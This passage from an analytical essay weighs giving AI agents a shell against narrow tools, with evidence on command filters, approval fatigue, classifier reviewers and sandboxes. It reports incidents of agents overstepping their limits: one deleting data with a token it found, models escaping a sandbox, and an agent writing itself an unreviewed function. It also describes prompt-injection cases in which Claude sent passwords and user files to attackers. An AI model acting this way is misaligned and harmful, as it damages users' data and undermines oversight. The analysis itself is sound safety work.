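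Vercel reports that the old version averaged about 12 steps per query and that the failed query took 100. These figures can't both describe the same five runs, because one 100-step query among five would raise the mean to at least 20.

More importantly, the test didn't compare limited with unlimited access to the database, because the agent could query it both before and after the change, apparently with the same rights. Vercel says in its post that it stripped the agent down to a single tool that runs shell commands, but the published code also includes `ExecuteSQL`, which was one of the original 17 tools. The 16 tools Vercel removed had helped the model understand the data, plan a query or present the answer.

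Vercel copies the documentation files into the sandbox where the shell runs. These files define each measure in the company's data and explain how the tables are related. The old tools summarized the files for the model, while the new version lets the model search them with `grep`, a standard program for finding text. The experiment therefore shows that Opus 4.5 read the documentation better on its own than through Vercel's summaries, but not whether a developer should give an agent more power over a database.

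Vercel also says the change worked only because the documentation was already good. If table names were confusing and the links between tables undocumented, it says, an agent with a shell would just produce "faster bad queries". Vercel sells the sandbox that the new version uses, so it had a commercial reason to publish this result.

### When SQL beat the shell

A month later Vercel published *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, a test in which the shell did much worse. Bash is the most common shell on Linux. The guest post is by Ankur Goyal, the founder of Braintrust, which makes software for evaluating AI systems. Goyal's team gave three agents the same questions about a collection of GitHub issues and proposed code changes. One agent queried a database with SQL, one used Bash to search the same data in files, and one could only search and read files with basic tools.

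| Agent | Accuracy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Bash | 52.7% | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| Search and read tools | 63.0% | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

The Bash agent wrote commands that chained five or more programs, but they didn't make its answers more accurate, and even the agent with two basic file operations did better.

Part of the difference came from faults in the test. Simple commands timed out because Vercel's Bash tool was slow with 68,000 files. The Bash agent also didn't know how the files were organized, and five questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. Vercel says the gap "narrowed considerably" after the team fixed these problems. In Braintrust's version of *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Goyal (2026) adds that his team reran the experiments, but neither version gives the new scores. The table therefore exaggerates the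 shell's disadvantage by an unknown amount.

The team also tried an agent with both Bash and SQL. It often ran a query and then searched the files to check the answer. This agent consistently reached 100% accuracy but used about twice as many tokens as the SQL agent, which occasionally made mistakes in later runs.

The test compares two open-ended interfaces, raw SQL and a shell, so it doesn't show that narrow tools beat a shell. SQL suits these questions better. An agent can find out how many open issues mention security with one SQL statement, but with a shell it has to search thousands of files. The questions only required the agent to read data, so it would presumably have answered them just as well with a read-only account. The shop's developers could therefore remove an agent's right to change data without losing accuracy on questions like these.

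### Coding agents, from designed tools to Bash

Coding agents once needed specially designed tools but now manage well without them. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo commands made for language models. With these, the model could search a project and get at most 50 results, view a file 100 lines at a time, and replace a range of lines. If an edit introduced a syntax error, the software discarded it and asked the model to try again.

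On 300 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in Python software, SWE-agent fixed 18.0% and an agent with only a Linux shell fixed 11.0%. The paper's headline gain is larger, at 10.7 points, but it compares SWE-agent, which had seen a worked example, with a shell agent that hadn't. The difference was 7 points when both saw an example and 9 when neither did.

Yang and colleagues built the new commands on top of the shell, which the agent could still use, so their result shows the value of adding good tools to a shell, not of replacing it. The experiment also shows how much tool design matters, because the agent did worse with a badly designed search tool than without one. This second search tool showed results one at a time, as a text editor does. The agent tended to step through every match until it ran out of money or room in its context, and it fixed only 12.0% of the problems,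 compared with 15.7% when it had no special search tool.

Later models needed fewer specialized tools. SWE-bench now has a separate leaderboard, SWE-bench Bash Only, where every model works with a simple loop and a Bash shell. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) reports that this agent, mini-SWE-agent, scores above 74%. That is far more than SWE-agent's 18%, but both the models and the selection of problems had changed. The leaderboard shows that a strong coding agent no longer needs extra tools, but not whether the same models would do better with them, because every model is tested with the same interface.

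The same 2026 paper tested coding agents that could only run code. They were cheaper than agents with the usual tools in three of four settings, and the difference was statistically significant in two of those three.

Philipp Schmid (2026), in *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, compared a shell with narrow tools more directly. A few months earlier he had advised developers to give coding agents separate tools for reading and editing files, because a careless shell command could fill the model's context with text or damage a file through bad quoting. In September 2026 he tried two setups on the same coding tasks, one centered on a shell and the other with separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching. He reports that the shell setup performed "on par or better", but he doesn't name the model or give the scores or the number of tasks, so readers can't tell how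 much better it was.

His examples are more useful than his result. In one, an agent has to find which parts of a website fail most often, using compressed logs too large for the model to read. It writes a short program that loads the logs into a temporary database, matches errors with requests and returns five lines of results. A `read_file` tool would be little help here, and few developers would think to write a `rank_failing_endpoints` tool before somebody asked for one.

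Schmid still keeps a tool for viewing images, because a shell returns only text, and he considers a dedicated browser tool better than controlling a browser from the command line. He also expects the harness to limit long outputs and block dangerous actions, so his shell isn't unrestricted.

### Which losses come from narrowness

The missing order tool was a flaw in one tool set, and a developer could fix it without loosening the agent's other restrictions. The same is true of the missing fields. A `create_incident` tool with 40 optional fields can still only create incidents. It needs more checks than a tool with five fields, but the worst damage it could do is probably about the same. Clumsy search tools like the one Yang and colleagues tried are also a design problem.

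Lists and reports are a little harder to cover with narrow tools, because a developer can't anticipate every combination of filters that somebody may want. The developer can provide a generic read-only tool instead. The agent then loses little capability, although it could still disclose sensitive data.

Even with the best narrow tools, an agent would still be less capable in three situations. The first is a request that nobody foresaw, such as a customer wanting to drop one item from order 1042. The second is work that combines many operations, like Schmid's log analysis or a correction to 600 orders, where the agent needs to write a small program but has nowhere to run it. The third is recovery from a dead end. In its iPad run, the terminal agent tried several wrong addresses before it found the one that accepted orders. An agent with narrow tools can retry with different values, but if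 no tool does what it needs, it has nothing else to try.

None of these experiments measures how large those losses are. To measure them, researchers would have to let a developer write narrow tools after seeing one sample of real requests, then test the agent on a new sample. The 35 to 40 points in the ServiceNow study probably greatly overestimate the loss for an agent with tools designed for those tasks. They could underestimate it for software development, where nearly every task is new and most involve running code.

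## Can a sandbox, a filter or an approval make a shell safe enough?

If an agent needs a shell, developers can limit how it uses it. The harness can check each command against a list, or send it to a person or a second model for approval. Developers can also isolate the process so that even a disastrous command can't reach anything valuable.

| Method | What gets checked | Who or what decides | What remains possible |
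|---|---|---|---|
| Command list | The text of the command | Fixed rules in the harness | Any harmful effect written in a way the rules don't cover |
| Human approval | The text, plus whatever the person knows about the project | The user | Anything the user approves without reading or understanding it |
| Classifier model | The text and the user's earlier requests | A second model | Anything the model misjudges |
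| Sandbox or virtual machine | Each attempt to reach a file or a network address | The operating system or the virtual machine | Anything inside the boundary, and anything a permitted address offers |

### Lists of commands

Most coding agents come with a list of rules for shell commands. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, counted 120 built-in rules in OpenAI's Codex, 122 in VS Code Copilot and about 150 in Claude Code, but none in Cursor. Users can add their own. A Claude Code rule can allow a matching command, block it, or require the user's approval first. The harness enforces these rules, so they constrain an agent more reliably than written instructions like the ones PocketOS's agent ignored.

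A filter rule is weak because it matches the text of a command, while the owner of the data cares about the command's effect. A shell is a programming language that can start almost any other program on the machine, so there are endless ways to write a command with the same effect. Whoever writes a list of forbidden commands would have to foresee all of them. `cancel_order` avoids this problem because it gives the model no command to reword.

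The same command can also have different effects in different projects. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which follows instructions stored in the project. Those instructions delete only the build folder in one project but delete the source code and its history in another, so a rule based only on the command's text can't distinguish the two cases.

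A list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the harness can stop anything its author didn't foresee. If every entry were one exact command with no variable parts, the list would amount to a set of narrow tools. But a coding agent has to run programs it has just written, and a rule that permits this permits nearly everything. Many users write such rules anyway. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had added a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. It says 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. (Anthropic doesn't say whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.)

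Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that filters of this kind contributed to the misuse in 52 of them. In 77, an agent used the shell to do what a restriction on its file tools was meant to prevent, which is the danger of providing a general tool alongside narrow ones. People rarely report the commands a filter stopped, so these counts don't measure how often filters work.

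Command lists still catch careless commands written in their usual form. Lecture slides from UT Austin call these lists guardrails against accidents, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that a rule against a command isn't "a security boundary around the program".

### Asking a person

At its launch, Claude Code let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. A person can know things that no rule contains, such as which of two databases is live. But Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and became less attentive as they saw more prompts. Anthropic's August 2026 figure for the approval rate is 97%.

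Both percentages come from the company's own usage data. They measure how often users approved commands, which doesn't show how often approval was a mistake. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them.

To measure how often people approve dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

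The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had little to lose from a wrong click, and developers guarding their own database might do better. Fading attention probably contributes to the decline over a session, but people who approve everything quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a developer shouldn't count on routine approvals to catch a disaster.

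*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites evidence that repeated warnings receive less attention over time and that displaying a permission request doesn't ensure that users understand it. More attention wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the prompt shows the same text that a filter reads. Grigorev understood `terraform destroy` and still approved it, because he didn't know which state file it would use.

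Asking for approval less often may help. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were presumably just not what the user wanted, but people do seem to read the plans.

### Asking another model

Anthropic has since handed most of these approvals to a classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions into those that may run and those that may not. This "auto mode" became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

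1. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review.
2. For shell commands and most other actions, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons about the action at more length and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

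The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve a call. It also removes the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions.

Anthropic says auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. An overeager agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorized, as PocketOS's agent did when it used a token it had found. This figure comes from only 52 real cases in Anthropic employees' sessions, about nine of which got through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 91%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterward, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

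The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Anthropic could have made it stricter by using the quick check alone, which missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions. But that check also blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls, which would have interrupted the agent often. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated a vague request as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize overwriting the project's shared history.

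In the tester study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action on the level of damage to a production system that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

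OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex, and the figures for it also come from the company. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. It reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. In the paper's illustration of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed, and the reviewer denied seven of the other 720.

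Outside evidence is more limited. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, on which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

Replacing manual approval with a classifier is probably a large improvement for a user who clicks through every prompt, but Anthropic itself says it is "arguably a regression" for one who reads every command carefully. Neither manual approval nor a classifier lowers the worst-case damage. If each overeager action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of four got through would be more than 50%.

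### Running the command before approving it

Wu and colleagues built a reviewer called Caper that judges commands by their effects instead of their text. It saves a copy of the state of the agent's container, a kind of sandbox, then runs the command in the container with the network switched off. Software records which files the command changed, which passwords it read and which addresses it tried to contact. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the container keeps the changes. Otherwise, the software restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

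On 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of development requests that can go wrong, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. On 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool the agent had to run, Caper's rate was 7.8%, while the others' ranged from 35.3% to 94.1%. Each of these 102 tasks also had a version with the same command but a harmless tool, and Caper wrongly blocked only 1.0% of those versions.

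These results support the argument against judging commands by their text. They aren't a fair estimate of auto mode as Anthropic sells it, because Wu and colleagues used another company's model as its classifier. Wu and colleagues also wrote the hidden-harm tasks themselves, by extending an earlier benchmark.

Caper can undo a bad command only because every change stays inside the container. It couldn't undo a payment or a deletion on Railway's servers, so Wu and colleagues keep outgoing connections switched off.

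### What a sandbox bounds

In a sandbox, the operating system blocks any access outside a set boundary, whatever the command looks like, and applies the same limits to every program the command starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and can typically touch only the current workspace. Claude Code's sandbox, which users have to switch on, was more permissive in the May 2026 documentation. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a shell command could read most of the computer, but could write only in the working folder and contact only approved addresses.

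A sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. An agent that can read secret files and use the network freely can send the secrets out, and one that can change system files may be able to give itself network access.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This doesn't show that accidents fell, since a developer could eliminate prompts by switching them off. Fewer prompts improve safety only to the extent that the sandbox contains the agent and users read the remaining prompts more carefully, and the 84% figure doesn't measure either.

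The strongest argument for a sandbox is that it can stop an attack that no approval would have stopped. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step told the agent to read a file of cloud passwords and send it to an outside server. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the passwords 24 times. A classifier that checks whether the user asked for an action would have had no reason to block this one, because the user did ask for it. A sandbox that kept the password file out of reach or blocked the outside server would have stopped every attempt.

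But a sandbox can be badly set up. By default, if Claude Code couldn't start its sandbox, it showed a warning and ran the commands without one. The agent could also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, which returned the decision to a tired user. Administrators can switch off both behaviors, but Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of a sandbox that suited the work badly, for example by blocking tests or builds. They say that repeated requests to run something outside the sandbox push users to disable it altogether.

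The boundary can also fail. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models had escaped a sandbox in order to complete a task.

### What remains inside the boundary

The agent needs to change the project's files, so a sandbox has to let it write to them. If the only copy of a week's work is in the workspace, one command can still destroy it. Version control helps if the history is stored outside the workspace. In the junction accident, the agent deleted the local Git history along with the files.

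Permission to read can matter as much as permission to write. Under Claude Code's default sandbox, an agent in the same position as PocketOS's could still have read a token from almost any file on the machine. Its first request to Railway would have prompted the developer to approve a new address. But if the developer had already approved that address for the staging work, the deletion would have gone through, because the sandbox's network filter checked only the server's name, not the request.

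Permitting an address therefore permits every function that the agent can reach there. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The machine could contact Anthropic's service, which the product needs in order to work and which also accepts file uploads. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The filter let the upload through because the address was permitted.

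Anthropic fixed this with a program that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own access token. The address stayed open, but the agent could no longer use it for someone else's account. Anthropic says the virtual machine and the other standard components held up in its deployments, while the parts its own engineers wrote around them failed. That is one company's experience, but it is a reason to use an established sandbox instead of writing one.

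### Narrowing beneath the shell

The access token check limits an operation without limiting the commands the agent can write. Claude Cowork does something similar with files. Users can share a folder with the virtual machine in read-only, read-write, or read-write-no-delete mode. In the last mode, the agent can still write any command, but any attempt to delete a file in the folder fails. The author of the restriction doesn't have to list the commands that delete files, because the check happens when a program attempts the deletion.

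A no-delete folder restricts deletion but leaves other operations open. An agent that may write to a file can presumably still replace its contents with nonsense. Of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues could identify, 39% were deletions and 44% were writes, such as replacing source code with a stub or emptying a file. To protect against harmful writes, the folder would also need to keep earlier versions of its files.

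A folder can also contain a link that points outside it, so the software has to follow the link before checking whether the destination is permitted. Anthropic gives this warning about Cowork's shared folders. The script in the junction accident had a similar flaw.

Claude Code's web version applies the same idea to Git. The real Git credentials stay outside the sandbox. When the agent sends changes to the shared project, a separate program adds the credentials only after checking, among other things, that the changes are going to the branch the user configured. Anthropic has in effect given the agent a narrow tool for the one operation that affects other people, while letting it use Git freely on its own copy.

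### When isolation can replace narrow tools

Isolation can replace narrow tools when the agent works on a disposable copy and can't reach live credentials. Suppose the shop's developers want an agent to rewrite the code that handles orders. They can give it a shell in a virtual machine with a copy of the code, invented orders, and no network access apart from a repository of approved software packages. If the agent deletes every file and empties every table, the developers lose the afternoon's work and start again from a fresh copy. Narrow tools would reduce that loss very little and would make the job much harder.

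The copy has to be truly disposable. If it contains real customers' addresses, the agent can still disclose them through any server it is allowed to contact. If the sandbox contains a password for the live database, the copy doesn't protect that database. And if the developers deploy the finished code without reviewing it, a mistake that was harmless in the sandbox can do damage in the live system.

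In the junction accident, a sandbox that let the agent write only to the copies would have enforced the developer's request, provided it handled junctions correctly.

Isolation can't replace narrow tools when the task is to change a live system. To cancel order 1042, the support agent needs a connection to the real orders table and an account that can change it. A sandbox around the shell can keep the agent away from the shop's files and every other server, but it has to allow that connection. If the account can update any order, the agent can still cancel all 400,000. Running the command on a copy first would show how many orders it changes, but somebody would still have to decide whether that number was right.

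A classifier would probably notice a statement that cancels 400,000 orders. It would have much more trouble with one that cancels the wrong customer's order, because that statement differs from a correct one only in a number. The ownership check in `cancel_order` catches this error. Anthropic still sensibly advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems, but staff at a shop with hundreds of cancellations a day would soon develop approval fatigue. For such work, the limit has to be in the tool, the database or the account, where it applies to every call even when nobody is paying attention.

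## Why do developers keep giving agents a shell?

Developers know that a shell is risky, but many choose one anyway. The largest usage dataset shows a move toward open-ended tools, although it covers shells only indirectly.

### What developers install

Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers that developers published on GitHub and Smithery, a registry of such servers, between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein used a language model to classify each tool by whether it perceives, reasons or acts, and by whether it is narrow or general. Stein estimated use from monthly download counts in the main Python and JavaScript package registries, which were available for 3,854 of the servers.

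Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Tools for particular software products drove the early growth, and tools that control a browser or a whole computer drove most of the later growth. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose downloads were of servers that could act as well as read.

Most published tools are still narrow in Stein's sense. General-purpose tools make up 14% of those published but 45% of downloads over the whole period, so the average general-purpose tool got about five times as many downloads as the average narrow one. The difference doesn't prove developers prefer general tools, because almost anyone can use a browser tool, while only a company's customers need a tool for its product.

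Downloads also don't measure how often a tool is used. A tool that a developer installs once and calls 10,000 times counts for less than one that ten new virtual machines install and never use. The counts leave out servers that companies host remotely, and Stein warns that they may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. The labels are also uncertain, since human experts agreed with the model's general-or-narrow label only 72% of the time. If the labeling errors stayed constant over time, they would distort the level more than the trend, but a rise of nine points is small compared with that much disagreement.

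Stein found that code execution, the category that includes shells, contributed only slightly to the growth in action tools. This is weak evidence about shells in particular, because coding agents such as Claude Code come with one, and their users don't need to download an MCP server to get it. The agents themselves are better evidence. In May 2025, Terminal-Bench's developers, whose benchmark tests agents that work in a terminal (the text window where people type shell commands), listed Cursor, Manus, Devin, Goose, OpenHands and Codex as popular agents that act through one.

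Some developers have publicly stated their reasons for choosing a shell, mostly in blog posts and guides from companies that sell models or agent software. Other reasons given here are inferences from what developers stand to gain.

### Commands the model already knows

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises developers to build on tools that Claude understands well, and its main examples are the shell and the text editor. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used only those two tools to solve 49% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, which was the best result at the time. Anthropic acknowledges that Bash wasn't designed for agents, but says Claude knows how to use it and keeps getting better at it.

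Malik and colleagues attribute models' familiarity with the shell to training data, which includes millions of shell commands from manuals, programming forums and open-source projects. But a model knows a new MCP tool only from the description it reads while working. *Harness engineering*, a guide by the software consultancy Software Mansion, gives the same reason for preferring GitHub's command-line program to its MCP server.

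So models' familiarity with the shell is a documented reason for giving them one, but how much it improves their work is mostly inferred. Malik and colleagues say models are significantly more accurate with shell commands that nobody has explained to them, but they report no experiment. In results from Bechard and colleagues, however, an `api_call` tool that was new to the models matched the shell. The models had no documentation, so they presumably remembered how to write requests to ServiceNow or GitLab. On those tasks, knowing the platform seems to have mattered more than knowing the shell.

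Familiarity helps with destructive commands too. A model that knows Terraform well is more likely to get `terraform destroy` right the first time.

Malik and colleagues' overall comparison needs the same caution. They award the shell three of 14 dimensions (setup cost, familiarity and speed on simple tasks), award MCP nine, and call two a tie. They also plot scores for both interfaces from 0 to 10. These scores are the researchers' judgments, with no repeatable measurement procedure behind them.

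### Writing and maintaining the tools

A shell is already on the machine, while somebody has to write, test and maintain every narrow tool. For `cancel_order`, that work covers the ownership check, the locked counter and the archive. If the shop later adds a "partly shipped" status, somebody has to decide how the tool should handle it.

Vercel gives this reason from its own experience. Before it removed most of its data agent's tools, the team had to add a patch for every unusual case and readjust the software for every new model. Vercel says the team spent more time maintaining this software than improving the agent, but it doesn't give hours for either.

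In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, Zunic describes a similar case at Browser Use, a company he co-founded, whose software lets agents control a web browser. The company had written thousands of lines of code to help models find and click things on a page. It also had separate programs to catch the many ways a Chrome tab can crash, and had to update them to match Chrome's internals. Zunic describes a replacement of about 600 lines that lets the agent write Python and use Chrome's own low-level commands.

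Both companies were mainly maintaining tools that helped the model do the work. Tools that limit damage should need less adjustment when the model changes, because the ownership check in `cancel_order` works the same way whichever model makes the call. That check does have to change when the shop's rules or database change.

Writing tools is probably also getting faster. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. These are probably underestimates, because the method detects only labeled traces, such as a coding agent's name in the project's history. A coding agent could probably write most of `cancel_order` in a few minutes. AI assistance saves less time on tools meant to restrict the agent, because somebody still has to decide on the limits and check that the code enforces them.

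### Space in the context

The tool descriptions that a harness sends at the start take up space in the model's context. Malik and colleagues estimate that a server with 80 tools, such as GitHub's, needs about 700 tokens for each description, or roughly 55,000 in total. That would fill 43% of a 128,000-token context before the agent had read the user's files. A shell needs no such list, although Malik and colleagues note that its users typically add 200 to 600 tokens of instructions.

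Developers can avoid most of this overhead by loading descriptions on demand, which Malik and colleagues call progressive disclosure. The harness gives the model only two tools at the start: `get_tool(name)`, which returns the description of a named tool, and `invoke_tool(name, args)`, which runs it. Together they take about 170 tokens. An agent that then uses two of GitHub's 80 tools loads another 1,400 tokens of descriptions.

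| Server | Tools used | Tokens if all descriptions load at the start | Tokens if they load on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 80 tools | 2 | 55,000 | 1,570 |
| File system, 13 tools | 2 | 2,100 | 520 |
| Database, 8 tools | 3 | 4,200 | 1,220 |

The figures are worked examples, not measurements from running agents. The saving comes from the tools the agent doesn't use, so an agent that used all 80 would save nothing. The 170 tokens don't seem to include a list of tool names, which the agent would need before it could ask for a tool. The extra step can also go wrong, as it did for two of the models that had to unlock roles in Stettler and colleagues' experiment.

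The price of long descriptions also depends on caching. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text stored from an earlier request, so the same 55,000 tokens cost much less on the second call. They still take up the same space in the context. Adding or removing a tool partway through a session makes the stored copy useless, so Anthropic recommends a search tool that adds new descriptions at the end of the context.

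Software Mansion cites context as a reason to avoid GitHub's MCP server, which it says has "far too many tools". This objection applies to long tool lists, but a list of narrow tools can be short. If the shop's agent had five narrow tools, their descriptions would take about 3,500 tokens at Malik and colleagues' rate. The objection is stronger for an agent that has to cover a whole platform, which would need hundreds of single-operation tools.

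A shell doesn't always save tokens, either. Malik and colleagues estimate that agents working alone in a shell can use three to eight times as many tokens as idealized projections suggest, because they retry failed commands and misread free-form output. Bechard and colleagues measured costs and found that neither the shell nor the ready-made tools were consistently cheaper.

An agent that can run code can also keep unneeded data out of its context. For example, it can extract one column of a large table and read only that. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when the model could filter its tools' output this way. This is a good reason to let an agent run code, but the code could run in a sandbox without access to live systems.

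### Requests that nobody listed

Osmani points out in *Agent Harness Engineering* that a harness can run only the tools it has code for. Schmid writes in *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* that with a shell, nobody has to predict every useful operation.

In one of his examples, a developer wants to know which past change made a test fail intermittently. The agent writes a script that searches earlier versions in a separate copy of the project. The script runs the test five times on each version it tries and treats the version as faulty if three or more runs fail. As with his log analysis, few developers would have a narrow tool ready for this.

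This reason is documented, and for software development it is hard to dispute. It is much weaker for the shop's support agent, because most of the requests it receives fall into a few familiar types.

Zunic describes an agent that needed to upload a file but had no function for it, because the developers had forgotten to write one. The agent could edit its own helper functions, so it wrote `upload_file()` and finished the job. The developers found out later from the record of code changes.

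An agent with a fixed set of tools would have stopped and reported that it couldn't upload files. Here the new function was harmless and useful, but the agent had given itself an operation nobody had reviewed. If the missing function had been `refund_order()`, the shop might have preferred the agent to stop.

### Terminals as the default

Some developers may never deliberately choose to give an agent a shell, because the software they build with includes one. Anthropic promotes its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, partly by saying that developers don't have to write tools before they start. The kit includes tools for reading files, running commands and editing code, and a short sample program that fixes a bug lists the shell as one of three allowed tools. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* describes an agent as an application that plans its own steps and calls tools to "read files, run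 commands, or edit code", a description that hardly fits a support agent whose only tool is `cancel_order`.

We are inferring how the documented default affects developers. People often keep the settings they start with, and a developer who copies the sample gets a shell without comparing it with alternatives. But many developers who choose a coding kit would presumably have chosen a shell anyway.

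Benchmarks may also encourage developers to give agents a shell. Terminal-Bench tests agents in a terminal because terminals are text-based, powerful, easy to sandbox and useful in real work. Its developers also built Terminus, a simple agent with only a terminal, to compare models on equal terms. Terminal-Bench has since expanded beyond coding. Version 3.0 (2026) has tasks that produce music scores, engineering drawings and business decisions, and its sponsors include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The instructions for Terminal-Bench 4.1.0 use Claude Code as the example agent.

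A company that wants a high score on Terminal-Bench has a reason to train its models to use a terminal well. As models get better at this, developers have more reason to give agents a shell. This feedback loop is a plausible inference. The first release of Terminal-Bench included plans for software to train agents on its tasks, but those plans don't show that companies trained their models that way.

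Developers also learn little from the scores about the damage an agent might do. In version 3.0, the benchmark's software copies the files the agent produced into a separate container and tests them there. An agent that produced the right file and deleted everything else in its own container would presumably still pass. That is reasonable for a benchmark, because the container is disposable. Terminal-Bench's developers assumed from the beginning that each agent would run in a sandbox, because they considered agents too unreliable to run without one. A developer who picks a high-scoring agent from the leaderboard and runs it beside a live database is not taking that precaution.

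### The Bitter Lesson

The most ambitious argument for shells is that they are bound to outperform hand-built tools in the long run. It comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton describes a pattern in which researchers improve a system at first by building their own knowledge of a subject into it. Then progress levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes it.

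One of Sutton's examples is chess. Many researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Sutton reports similar histories in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He attributes them to the falling price of computation, which keeps making search and learning more powerful while human knowledge stays much the same.

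Schmid and Zunic both apply this to agents. They treat the model as the general method and specialized tools as the built-in knowledge. A shell or direct control of a browser lets the model use everything it has learned, while a fixed set of tools limits it to what a developer thought of. Zunic's earlier slogan, "Maximal action space, then restrict", did allow for limits.

Some parts of a harness do follow Sutton's pattern. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when its context was nearly full, so the company added resets that cleared the context. Opus 4.5 did not have the problem, and the resets became "dead weight". The tools that Vercel removed had also become unnecessary, since they summarized documentation that a newer model could read for itself.

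But Sutton compares methods by how well they perform and leaves out how much damage a failure can do. His examples include chess programs, which can lose a game, and speech recognizers, which can get a word wrong, but no system that can delete its owner's records. If a shell let an agent finish five more tasks in every 100 but raised the worst-case damage from 4,000 euros to 32 million euros, the Bitter Lesson wouldn't help the shop decide whether to give the agent a shell.

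Some limits also fall outside Sutton's warning, which is about building in people's ideas of how to solve a problem. The ownership check in `cancel_order` enforces what the shop permits, much as the rules of chess restrict a program's moves without teaching it strategy. A more capable model might need less help finding the right order, but the shop still wouldn't want it to cancel another customer's order.

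A single tool often both simplifies a task for the model and restricts what the model can do. For example, a `create_incident` tool with five fields simplifies a complicated form and prevents the model from changing the other fields. A stronger model may no longer need the simplification. But if the developer then replaces the tool with a shell, the restriction disappears too, unless someone has also enforced it through account permissions or in the database.

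### Who pays for an accident?

Perhaps vendors and developers underweight the damage because other people bear it. Suppose a contractor builds the shop's agent and could write narrow tools for 3,000 euros. A shell with database access would cost nothing extra but carry a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs 400,000 euros. The expected loss is 4,000 euros a year, so the tools would pay for themselves within a year. If the contract makes the contractor liable for only a tenth of the loss, though, the contractor's own expected cost is 400 euros a year, and the shell looks cheaper. (All these figures are invented.)

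The logic is sound, but it hasn't been tested as an explanation of what vendors and developers actually do. Terms of service that disclaimed liability for lost data would show that a vendor could pass the loss on to customers, but not that this affected its products, because a vendor can limit its liability and still fear losing customers. A better test would compare developers who run agents on their own data with contractors who run them on a client's, to see which group gives its agents fewer rights.

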